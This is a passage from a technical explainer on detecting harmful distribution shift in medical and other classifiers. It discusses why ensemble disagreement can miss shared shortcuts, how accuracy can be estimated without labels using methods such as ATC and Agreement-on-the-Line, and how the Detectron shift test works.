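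Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on tissue slides, and 5% of the slides show a low-grade lesion that it correctly labels as cancer. If pathologists stop counting this lesion as cancer, accuracy drops to 90%, but entropy and mutual information stay the same on every slide. An alarm based on these measures with a false-alarm rate of 10% has a 10% chance of detecting the drop, however many networks the ensemble contains.

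The remedy is new labels, and fairly few can be enough. If the laboratory labels 200 recent slides and raises an alarm at 16 or more errors, the alarm will sound about 4% of the time when the model is 95% accurate and 86% of the time when it is 90% accurate. At the London clinics, the human readers were a partial substitute for new labels. If they adopted a new definition of cancer, they would change whom they recalled, so the gap between their recall rate and the system's might reveal the change.

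### Every member learns the same shortcut

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of images that each show a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Images in one class always pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck, so the digit and the vehicle are both clues to the correct class. A network can reach 95.4% accuracy using the vehicles alone.

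Four different architectures trained on the combined images all reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random hardly changed the networks' outputs. When the digits were replaced at random, accuracy fell to chance, but the overall distribution of the logits stayed the same.

An output monitor can't detect this harmful shift. If every ensemble member relies only on the digit, and zeros and ones are as common as before, then entropy, energy and mutual information keep the same distributions while accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Shah and colleagues warn that methods that use logits or softmax probabilities to detect shift may fail for this reason.

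Starting ensemble members from different random weights may not stop them from making the same mistakes. For a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, Shah and colleagues proved that training gives a simple clue roughly √d times the weight of a more complex one, with high probability over the starting weights. In an experiment, networks used only the simple clue, even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%. Ensembles of independently trained networks predicted somewhat better but still ignored the complex clues.

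These datasets make the shortcut unusually easy to learn. An experiment in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that models don't always share a shortcut. Ten pixels in each training image of a handwritten digit encoded the correct class, but the test images lacked this code.

| Network type | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble of ten | Log probability, one network | Log probability, ensemble of ten |
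|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 88.70% | 88.73% | −0.527 | −0.527 |
| Convolutional | 48.63% | 72.99% | −2.206 | −1.041 |

An ensemble's log probability for the correct class is higher than the average of its members' log probabilities unless they all give that class the same probability. If the single network is typical of the members, the fully connected networks made nearly identical predictions, including on the 11% of images they got wrong, so their disagreement would have given almost no warning. The convolutional networks lost much more accuracy, but averaging them gave a large gain, so their predictions must have differed.

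*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) cites earlier evidence that varying the members' starting weights and architectures doesn't work against strong shortcuts. One remedy it discusses is to train the members to give different predictions on unlabelled images in which the shortcut at least sometimes fails, such as images of zeros above trucks. To do this, a clinic would need comparable images from several scanners.

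*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that OrthoP, another way of training diverse networks, made predictions significantly more robust to random noise. More robust predictions don't necessarily produce better warnings. A monitor could also test the images directly, because zeros above trucks are a new combination even when the classifier's outputs look normal.

### More accurate Bayesian sampling

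Deep ensembles, dropout and SWAG approximate the Bayesian posterior only crudely. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a closer approximation performs better under shift. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that follows the posterior closely, to draw 90 sets of weights for small networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They then compared the averaged predictions with those of one ordinary network and a deep ensemble of ten.

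The HMC average was more accurate than the deep ensemble and the single network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but less accurate than even the single network on noisy ones. Among the convolutional digit classifiers, one version of the HMC average did no better than random guessing on images with added fog or brightness, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On house numbers, the HMC average was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the ensemble and the single network.

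The paper also cites an earlier experiment with a larger network. The HMC average was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it was 44% accurate and the ordinary network was 69% accurate.

#### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Suppose 10,000 pixels around the edge of every training mammogram are black, with a value of zero. In a fully connected network, the weights on these pixels always multiply zero, so the training data provide no information about them. Their posterior is the same as their prior, so HMC gives them random values drawn from the prior, while ordinary training with weight decay pushes them towards zero.

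If a new scanner turns the border slightly grey, with a value of 0.1, the random weights start to affect the predictions. With a prior variance of 0.01 per weight, the border adds a random number to the input of each first-layer unit, with a variance of

10,000 × 0.1² × 0.01 = 1

An ordinary network with zero weights on the border ignores the change. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, such as when two pixels always have equal values. Convolutional networks use the same weights across the whole image, so a black border alone doesn't leave any weight undetermined, but a constant pattern within every small patch does.

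Very little training data leaves more directions undetermined. In a test with 50 handwritten digits for training, the HMC average was 53.4% accurate, compared with 66.4% for an ordinary network. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

#### What this means for disagreement

Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, log probability and ECE, but not disagreement. Their explanation suggests that HMC members would disagree about the grey border, since each has different random weights for it. A clinic that used HMC members to monitor an ordinary network that ignores the border could get a false alarm.

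Deep ensembles have the opposite problem. Their members are ordinary networks, and with enough weight decay they all have weights near zero on the border. This makes them robust to a harmless grey edge, but if the new scanner showed breast tissue in that area, every member would also ignore a tumour there. Weight decay can thus make members agree where the training data don't constrain their answers, although ensembles are usually recommended because their members can disagree in those places. Izmailov and colleagues note that without weight decay, the undetermined weights would stay at their random starting values.

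The EmpCov prior was proposed as a remedy for HMC's errors. It sets the covariance of the first-layer weights to αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is small. Under this prior, the weights therefore vary little in directions where the training inputs didn't vary.

EmpCov improved accuracy on most shifts and made the HMC average competitive with deep ensembles, especially on images from other collections. The average still did worse than a single network when the contrast changed. EmpCov alone gave little improvement for convolutional digit classifiers, and with the ten-pixel shortcut it lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. Since EmpCov keeps members' predictions from responding to changes in the undetermined directions, it may remove a useful warning along with the errors.

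### Larger networks can disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from the fact that averaging the predictions of M independent networks divides their variance by M. Suppose a clinic has several ensembles of M networks each and treats each ensemble's average prediction as one member. As M grows, these members converge on the same prediction and their disagreement disappears.

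The individual networks still disagree, but this comparison no longer measures their disagreement. As in Jain and Bates's experiment, the mutual information across all the networks is the mutual information between ensembles plus the average mutual information within them. Regrouping the same networks into larger ensembles doesn't change the total, but it moves most of it into the within-ensemble term.

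Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, grouped into ensembles of 1 to 12. As the ensembles grew, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers fell towards zero, and the AUROC for detecting these images as out-of-distribution slowly declined. Kirsch considers the decline large enough to cancel the advantage of a leading method over a simple baseline.

However, part of the collapse may come from having fewer members to compare. Groups of 12 leave only two, which give a noisier estimate of disagreement than 24. A simpler regression experiment avoided this problem by always comparing ten ensembles, and it showed the same collapse.

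Kirsch then proposes that a wide network may act like an ensemble, because it averages over many internal units. Ensembles of such networks would then be ensembles of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch trained ten networks at each of several widths on handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs:

| Relative width | Rise in mean mutual information on clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy |
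|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32 | 0.099 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The rise in mutual information on clothing images nearly halved from the narrowest networks to the widest, but detection improved slightly. Mutual information must also have varied less among images of the same kind, so the smaller rise was still enough to tell clothing from familiar images. An engineer who replaces a small network with a larger one should set a new threshold, because the old one could miss many unfamiliar images.

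The results may be worse on harder tasks. Kirsch cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath that found a significant decline in out-of-distribution detection when similar networks learned CIFAR-10. The explanation is unproven, and Kirsch acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

#### Recovering members from one network

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it might be possible to extract the members. Kirsch learned ten masks for one digit classifier, each of which selects some of its weights. The training objective rewarded masks that differed from one another but still classified the training images well. The ten smaller networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks, but they didn't improve detection. Their predictive entropy separated clothing from digits less well than the original network's entropy.

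Kirsch turned pretrained ImageNet classifiers into ensembles without any further training by skipping the step that averages information across the photograph and treating each region as a separate member. This gave up to 49 members for the ResNet-type classifiers and up to 256 for MaxViT, a vision transformer. On ImageNetV2, the mutual information of the largest ensembles was generally better than the original ResNet classifiers' entropy at identifying predictions with low accuracy or log probability. But the ensembles were less well calibrated, and temperature scaling helped the original classifiers most. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising". Regions can also disagree because they show different parts of the scene, so their disagreement needn't reflect uncertainty about the weights.

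### Language models adapted from one base

Training several large language models from scratch is rarely practical, so ensemble members often start from the same pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper by freezing each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learning only a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

(This leaves out a constant scaling factor.) If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Usually A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

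A LoRA ensemble trains several corrections, each with different random starting values and a different data order. The members share one copy of W₀, which saves storage, but each still needs its own pass through the network. Laplace-LoRA trains one correction, then fits a Gaussian around the trained values of A and B, using the same curvature calculation as the last-layer Laplace approximation. It draws members from that Gaussian.

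In each adapted layer, member m turns an input h into W₀h + BₘAₘh. Each Aₘ responds to at most eight directions in h, so five members together respond to at most 40. If unfamiliar text changes h only in the other 4,056 directions, that layer's output changes by the same amount in all five members. The members can still diverge because of changes in the 40 directions or in other layers. But they all start with the same mistaken associations from pretraining, and fine-tuning corrects these only if its data reveal them.

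Ensembles failed under distribution shift in Seligmann and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned language models. Those results don't establish how LoRA ensembles or Laplace-LoRA would perform.

Chun and colleagues also tested their add-on network on language models answering familiar and unfamiliar questions. It improved uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a spread of possible answer probabilities, so engineers can compute mutual information from a single model.

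#### Separately built models also share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

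The pair most like two members fine-tuned from one base was a Llama 3.2 model that handles images and text and the related Llama 3.1 language model. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. These two were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, so comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of these errors.

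These tests don't measure how disagreement changes under shift. Some agreement can also arise without shared training, if one wrong option is especially plausible or the answer key contains a mistake.

Mixing models from different companies helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often in the first set of questions and 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. In the first set, having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average was associated with 13.5 points more agreement. Replacing members with more accurate ones can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing members' answers.

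*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

A minority answer could serve as a warning. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one model disagreed with the majority in at least about nine in ten of its errors. A monitor that flagged every question without unanimous agreement would catch these errors, but it might also flag too many correct answers for anyone to check.

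#### Repeated answers from one model

Language models usually sample each word from their predicted probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. This variation reflects one model's uncertainty, and the mutual information between members is zero because there is only one member. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, two of its answers will differ 48% of the time. A model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 1 will repeat it every time.

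Comparing sampled answers from two models mixes this variation with real disagreement between them. To separate the two, an evaluator can take the rate at which answers from different models differ and subtract the average rate at which answers from the same model differ. If the models give answer k the probabilities pₖ and rₖ, the result is

½ Σₖ (pₖ − rₖ)²

which is twice the variance score V for two members. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3. Their answers differ 66% of the time, while repeated answers from one model differ 30% of the time on average. The remaining 36 percentage points come from the difference between the models.

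*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models make the same mistake. It takes five answers to each question from each model and compares all 25 pairings. Among pairings with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. For four pairs of models tested on difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

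A low share can mean that the models make different mistakes or that they rarely fail on the same questions. The study therefore also accounts for each model's error rate and how often other models choose the same wrong answer, which helps distinguish mistakes that only two models share from mistakes that most models make.

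## Estimating lost accuracy from disagreement

An increase in disagreement among ensemble members on new inputs doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier has lost. If a clinic has decided to withdraw its classifier below 85% accuracy, it can't compare that limit with a mutual information of 0.18 nats. An accuracy estimate would also help the clinic ignore shifts that don't reduce accuracy, since these can raise uncertainty as well.

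Suppose a two-class classifier is 95% accurate on scans from an old scanner and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Images from a new scanner are slightly softer, which lowers every confidence to 0.85 but doesn't change any predicted class, and accuracy stays at 95%. Average entropy more than doubles, from 0.199 to 0.423 nats, so an entropy alarm would probably sound, even though a good accuracy estimate would stay at 95%.

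### Estimates from one network's confidence

The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the new inputs. In this example it is 85%, ten percentage points too low. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, describe two refinements that use labelled examples from before the shift:

- DOC-Feat starts from the accuracy on the labelled examples and subtracts the fall in average confidence. (The formula in their appendix has the sign of this fall reversed, which would make the estimate rise as confidence falls.)
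- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets an entropy threshold so that the share of labelled examples above it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new inputs below the threshold is the accuracy estimate. If a classifier is 90% accurate, 10% of the labelled scans lie above the threshold. If 25% of the new scans do, the estimate is 75%.

These estimates fail when confidence and accuracy don't change together. DOC-Feat also gives 85% for the harmless scanner change, which is too low. Under heavy corruption it overestimates accuracy. In Zamyatin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, it would have put the deep ensemble's accuracy at 77.4%, when the true figure was 57.5%.

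### When disagreement equals error

Suppose two networks each have an error rate of 10%. Their disagreement rate is zero if they make identical mistakes and 20% if they are never wrong on the same input. Nakkiran and Bansal found in 2020 that the disagreement rate of networks trained on separate datasets is usually close to their error rate, which would be 10% here. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that this is also roughly true of networks that share their training data and differ only in random choices, like the members of a deep ensemble.

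The table shows their averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on ordinary ones:

| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Networks trained on the same data disagreed slightly less often than they made errors. When Jiang and colleagues varied the networks' width, depth and batch size, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A disagreement rate of 10% would then suggest an error rate between 10% and 13%.

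#### The calibration condition

Their explanation depends on a kind of calibration. Imagine training a two-class network a huge number of times with different random choices, and let q be the share of these runs that choose "cancer" for a given scan. The runs are calibrated if, among all scans with the same q, a fraction q really do show cancer. The equality then follows in four steps:

1. Take all scans with a particular value of q.
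2. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such a scan if the first chooses "cancer" and the second "healthy", or the reverse. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
3. A fraction q of these scans show cancer, and a random run misses it with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are healthy, and a random run gets them wrong with probability q. The error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
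4. The two rates match for every value of q, so they also match over all the scans.

In this invented example, the runs are calibrated on the old scanner but not on the new one, although they vote in the same way on both:

| Share choosing "cancer" | Scans | Expected disagreements | With cancer, old scanner | Expected errors, old scanner | With cancer, new scanner | Expected errors, new scanner |
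|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 76 | 40 | 76 | 160 | 184 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 84 | 140 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 180 | 160 | 260 | 284 |

On the old scanner, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 16%. On the new one, the error rate rises to 28.4%, but the disagreement rate is still 16%.

The equality holds for groups of scans but not for every individual scan. If a scan shows cancer and only 5% of runs predict it, 95% of runs are wrong, but only 9.5% of pairs of runs disagree. The estimate describes a typical single network rather than the ensemble. On the old scanner, a majority vote over all the runs would make 100 errors instead of 160, so the estimate would be too pessimistic for a clinic that uses the ensemble's joint prediction.

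With more than two classes, expected disagreement equals expected error if calibration holds when all the classes are pooled. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two can't exceed the pooled calibration error. This bound was loose on CIFAR-10, where the calibration error was between 0.044 and 0.101 and the gap was between 0.012 and 0.033. They point out that the proof covers only the average over many pairs of networks, so it doesn't explain why a single pair's disagreement is usually so close to the error.

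### The objection that the argument is circular

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration condition is nearly the same as the conclusion. Let pₖ be the share of runs that choose class k for an input, and let y be the correct class. Averaged over the inputs,

expected disagreement rate = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

expected error rate = 1 − pᵧ

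The first quantity is the error rate the runs would have if their vote shares were the true class probabilities. If the two quantities are equal, the predicted error rate is correct on average, which follows almost immediately from calibration. But an engineer needs labels to check calibration on the new scans, and with those labels could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the note.

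Kirsch and Gal also show that the argument doesn't require an ensemble. If a single network's probabilities are calibrated in the same sense, two classes sampled from them differ as often as one sampled class is wrong. They conclude that the disagreement rate, like predictive entropy, measures total uncertainty rather than epistemic uncertainty alone. Two networks will often predict different classes for an ambiguous scan, even if more training data wouldn't improve either network's probabilities.

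The condition was tested with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration was measured first on the photographs where the networks disagreed least, then again as the others were gradually added. It worsened as disagreement rose, both on ordinary photographs and on the shifted CINIC-10 set, and was worse overall on the shifted set. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the data have shifted and the networks disagree, which is when an engineer most needs it.

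But error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. So disagreement can track error even where calibration fails, for reasons outside the proof. A constant gap would be easy to correct for, but measuring it takes some labelled examples from the shifted data.

### Does the equality survive a shift?

Jiang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for nine of the 12 changes of style. The exceptions were the changes from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. The match was often closer for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch, which surprised the researchers because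 networks with a shared starting point should agree too much.

A clinic can't tell in advance whether a new scanner will behave like the nine changes or the three. The estimate can also be badly wrong if the networks all rely on the same shortcut. Shah and colleagues' networks all relied on the digit, so they would rarely disagree on images with random digits, even though half their answers would be wrong.

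Even without calibration, two networks' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 30% of new scans, their average accuracy is at most 85%.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek and colleagues estimate accuracy without requiring disagreement to equal error. They start from the straight line that often relates networks' accuracy on normal data to their accuracy on shifted data. (Abe and colleagues used this line to test whether ensembles are unusually robust.) The line would be enough to predict a network's accuracy after a shift, but fitting it requires labelled shifted data.

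They found that agreement between pairs of networks, which is one minus the disagreement rate, often lies on almost the same line. Since measuring agreement doesn't take labels, an engineer can draw the agreement line and use it in place of the accuracy line. Both lines use the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. On this scale, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Writing the conversion as Φ⁻¹, the relation for each network is

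Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on normal data) + b

and the same slope a and intercept b apply to the agreement of each pair.

The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled normal data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair on normal data and on unlabelled shifted data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale, fit a line, and check that the points lie close to it.
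4. Put each network's normal accuracy into the equation and convert the result back to a percentage.

For CIFAR-10.1, the re-collected photographs, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on normal photographs has a probit value of 1.645, so the agreement line gives a probit value of 1.205 on CIFAR-10.1, or 88.6% accuracy. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, gives 87.9%.

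ALine-D also uses the agreement of each particular pair. For two networks, it sets

average probit accuracy on shifted data = probit agreement on shifted data + a × (average probit accuracy on normal data − probit agreement on normal data)

The last term corrects for any gap between the networks' agreement and their accuracy on normal data. If there is no gap, the estimate is their agreement on the shifted data, as in Jiang and colleagues' result. Each pair of networks gives one equation, and least squares combines the equations into an accuracy estimate for each network. Two networks give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three networks.

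#### How accurate the estimates are

Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. The table gives average errors in percentage points. "Agreement alone" means using the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate.

| Shifted data | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence | DOC-Feat | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.94 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
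| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Microscope images of cells | 0.27 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 8.69 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

ALine-D was usually the most accurate. ATC came close on several shifts with only one network, and it did better on ImageNetV2, with an error of 1.14 against ALine-D's 2.06. ATC was less reliable for networks with low accuracy on the shifted data, which are the ones a warning system most needs to find.

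A straight line fit poorly for the tissue slides and the wildlife photographs. On the slides, it explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. This is discouraging for a clinic, because the slides came from different hospitals. But engineers could at least have seen from the poor fit of the agreement points, without any labels, that they shouldn't trust the estimate. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D beats the other methods even where the line fits poorly, although average confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photographs in their own results.

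A good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected set, the agreement points lay almost exactly on a line, but its slope differed significantly from that of the accuracy line, and the average error was 3.93 points. Under concept shift, every pair would agree as often as before, so the line would fit perfectly and the method would predict no loss of accuracy.

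#### Which networks to compare

The networks need to vary in accuracy, because the ten pairs from five equally good networks may lie too close together to determine a line. Baek and colleagues got this variation from a single training run by saving the network at regular intervals. The average error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, larger than with separately trained networks but still fairly small.

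Fewer than 15 networks were often enough. Random sets of three gave an average error of about 2.5 points on ImageNetV2. Mixing architectures improved the estimates on two CIFAR-10 shifts and worsened them on satellite images. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, the agreement line generally had a different slope from the accuracy line. Neither group that studied the method has explained why the lines match for neural networks.

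### Fine-tuned foundation models

Engineers often adapt a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, instead of training one from scratch. Lightly fine-tuned copies of the same model may be so similar that their agreement falls less than their accuracy. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of training examples, and separate random samples of 10% of the training data.

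The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. Estimating 66% when the true score is 60% counts as a 10% error, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the previous table. The photograph tasks used models with new last layers on a frozen CLIP backbone, which was pretrained on images and captions, and the text tasks used fully fine-tuned language models.

| Shifted data | Random last layers | Data order | Data samples |
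|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 14.64% | 37.01% | 35.85% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.34% | 10.30% | 16.21% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.48% | 9.59% | 13.94% |
| Logical relations between sentences | 11.70% | 15.40% | 15.50% |

With the other two sources of variation, networks agreed almost as often on shifted data as on normal data, so the agreement line missed much of the fall in accuracy. An engineer who fine-tunes five copies of a model with the same initial last layer could therefore overestimate the model's accuracy because the copies are too alike. For networks trained from scratch over many epochs, all three sources worked.

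Saxena and colleagues also combined language models from different families, including GPT, OPT and Llama. After fine-tuning, the models lay on the same accuracy line, and the agreement between them lay on it too. Vision models with different pretraining can lie on different lines, so mixing them is riskier.

In the main comparison, ALine-D had an error of 3.61% on the Reddit questions, compared with 9.18% for DOC-Feat, 19.06% for ATC and 30.94% for average confidence. But that comparison left out shifts where the agreement points fitted a line poorly, and ATC did better than ALine-D on most of those. On ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, for example, ATC's error was 13.21% and ALine-D's was 50.10%. ATC still isn't a dependable fallback, because Baek and colleagues had found it much worse than ALine-D where the line failed. ALine-D also failed for saved versions of a language model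 that had received no fine-tuning.

### Tests from 2026

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) applies label-free accuracy estimates to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as products linked by shared customers. In a synthetic test, the estimate followed the true accuracy much more closely than an assumption of no change did, but the method overshot on two other datasets. According to the paper, researchers developed ATC and disagreement estimates mainly on images and text, where each input is separate. In a graph, a shift in one node also affects the predictions for its neighbours.

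Another approach compares the deployed model with an outside reference. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the deployed model's outputs inherit its biases. Its method, FRAP, adjusts a foundation model's predictions to match the deployed model's more closely, then combines the two, giving more weight to the more confident one. FRAP estimates accuracy by measuring how well the deployed model agrees with this combined prediction. The paper reports substantial improvements over earlier methods across a range of datasets. The combined prediction can still share the deployed model's mistakes, because it includes that model's predictions and because separately built models often make the same errors.

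### What each estimate requires

All these methods need a batch of unlabelled new inputs. They differ in what else the operator must have:

| Estimate | Networks | Labelled data from before the shift | What must hold on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | One | Only to correct the confidences | Confidence matches accuracy |
| DOC-Feat | One | Yes | Confidence falls as much as accuracy |
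| ATC | One | Yes | The share of inputs above the threshold matches the error rate |
| Disagreement rate | Two, trained separately | No | The runs' votes are calibrated on average |
| ALine-S or ALine-D | At least three, with varied accuracy | Yes | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line |

Importance weighting estimates accuracy from labelled data collected before the shift, without confidence scores. It gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs, then computes accuracy on the weighted set. It assumes that the relation between input and label hasn't changed, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes is a common assumption among estimators.

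Batch size matters less than these assumptions, because a larger batch reduces sampling error but not the error from a false assumption. With 200 new scans and a true disagreement rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. With 1,000 scans, the standard error is 0.9 points.

If a clinic can get labels for 200 randomly chosen new scans, it can measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 2.1 points, whatever caused the shift. That corresponds to an average error of about 1.7 points, slightly lower than ALine-D's on ImageNetV2. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful before such labels are available, which can take more than three years in British breast screening.

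## Testing a batch of inputs for harmful shift

Raising an alarm requires only a yes-or-no decision, not an estimate of the model's accuracy. Researchers have built tests that try to make this decision from as few as ten unlabelled inputs. The simplest checks whether an ensemble's entropy has changed. Two newer tests, Detectron and D3M, measure how much other classifiers can disagree with the deployed one.

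### Comparing entropy on old and new inputs

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, used an ensemble's entropy as a baseline for their own method. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the predictive entropy of normal inputs that the ensemble did not see in training, such as 1,000 scans from the old scanner.
2. Compute it for each input in the new batch.
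3. For every possible cut-off, find the share of normal inputs and the share of new inputs above it. The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic.
4. Sound the alarm if this statistic exceeds a threshold.

Suppose 20% of the old scans have an entropy above 0.4 nats, compared with 45% of the new ones, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap. The KS statistic is then 0.25. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.2 with 50 new scans and about 0.4 with ten, so only the larger batch would set off the alarm.

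An engineer can also find the threshold by running the whole test on many batches of normal inputs and choosing the value that only 5% of the batches exceed. With 100 batches, the number Ginsberg and colleagues used for their own method, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

Either way, the threshold limits false alarms only when nothing has changed. The KS statistic responds to any change in entropy, harmful or not, so the harmless scanner change that lowered every confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 would set off the alarm.

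### Detectron trains classifiers to disagree

Members of an ordinary ensemble disagree only by accident of training. Ginsberg and colleagues instead train new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one on the new batch, while still fitting the original training data. Their test, Detectron, works like this:

1. Copy the deployed classifier and continue training it on the labelled training data and the new batch. On the training data, reward correct answers. On the new batch, reward any class other than the deployed classifier's choice.
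2. Stop after a fixed amount of training, or earlier if the copy's accuracy on held-out normal data drops by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the inputs on which the copy now disagrees, and train another copy on the rest of the batch. Repeat this for up to five copies.
4. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees with the deployed classifier.
5. Do the same with 100 batches of normal inputs. Sound the alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate exceeds 95% of theirs.

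The last step is necessary because the copies train on the same inputs used to score them, so they will show some disagreement even on normal batches.

For an input x in the new batch, where the deployed classifier chooses class f(x), the loss that encourages disagreement is

−(1/(K − 1)) Σₖ ln gₖ(x), summed over every class k except f(x)

Here gₖ(x) is the probability that the copy assigns to class k. Detectron multiplies this loss by 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of inputs in the batch. If each correct training answer counts for one point, disagreeing on all 50 inputs of a batch adds only 50/51 of a point. One correct training answer should therefore always outweigh disagreement on the whole batch.

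A second version averages the predictions of the deployed classifier and the copies, then applies the KS test to the entropies.

### Why success at disagreeing suggests harm

A classifier that always gives the correct label would disagree with the deployed classifier exactly as often as the deployed classifier is wrong. So if the deployed classifier makes errors more often on new scans, at least one classifier fits the training data and disagrees with it more often on those scans than on the old ones. Detectron searches for such a classifier. If its copies can't disagree with the deployed classifier more than usual, the training data probably determine the answers on the new scans too.

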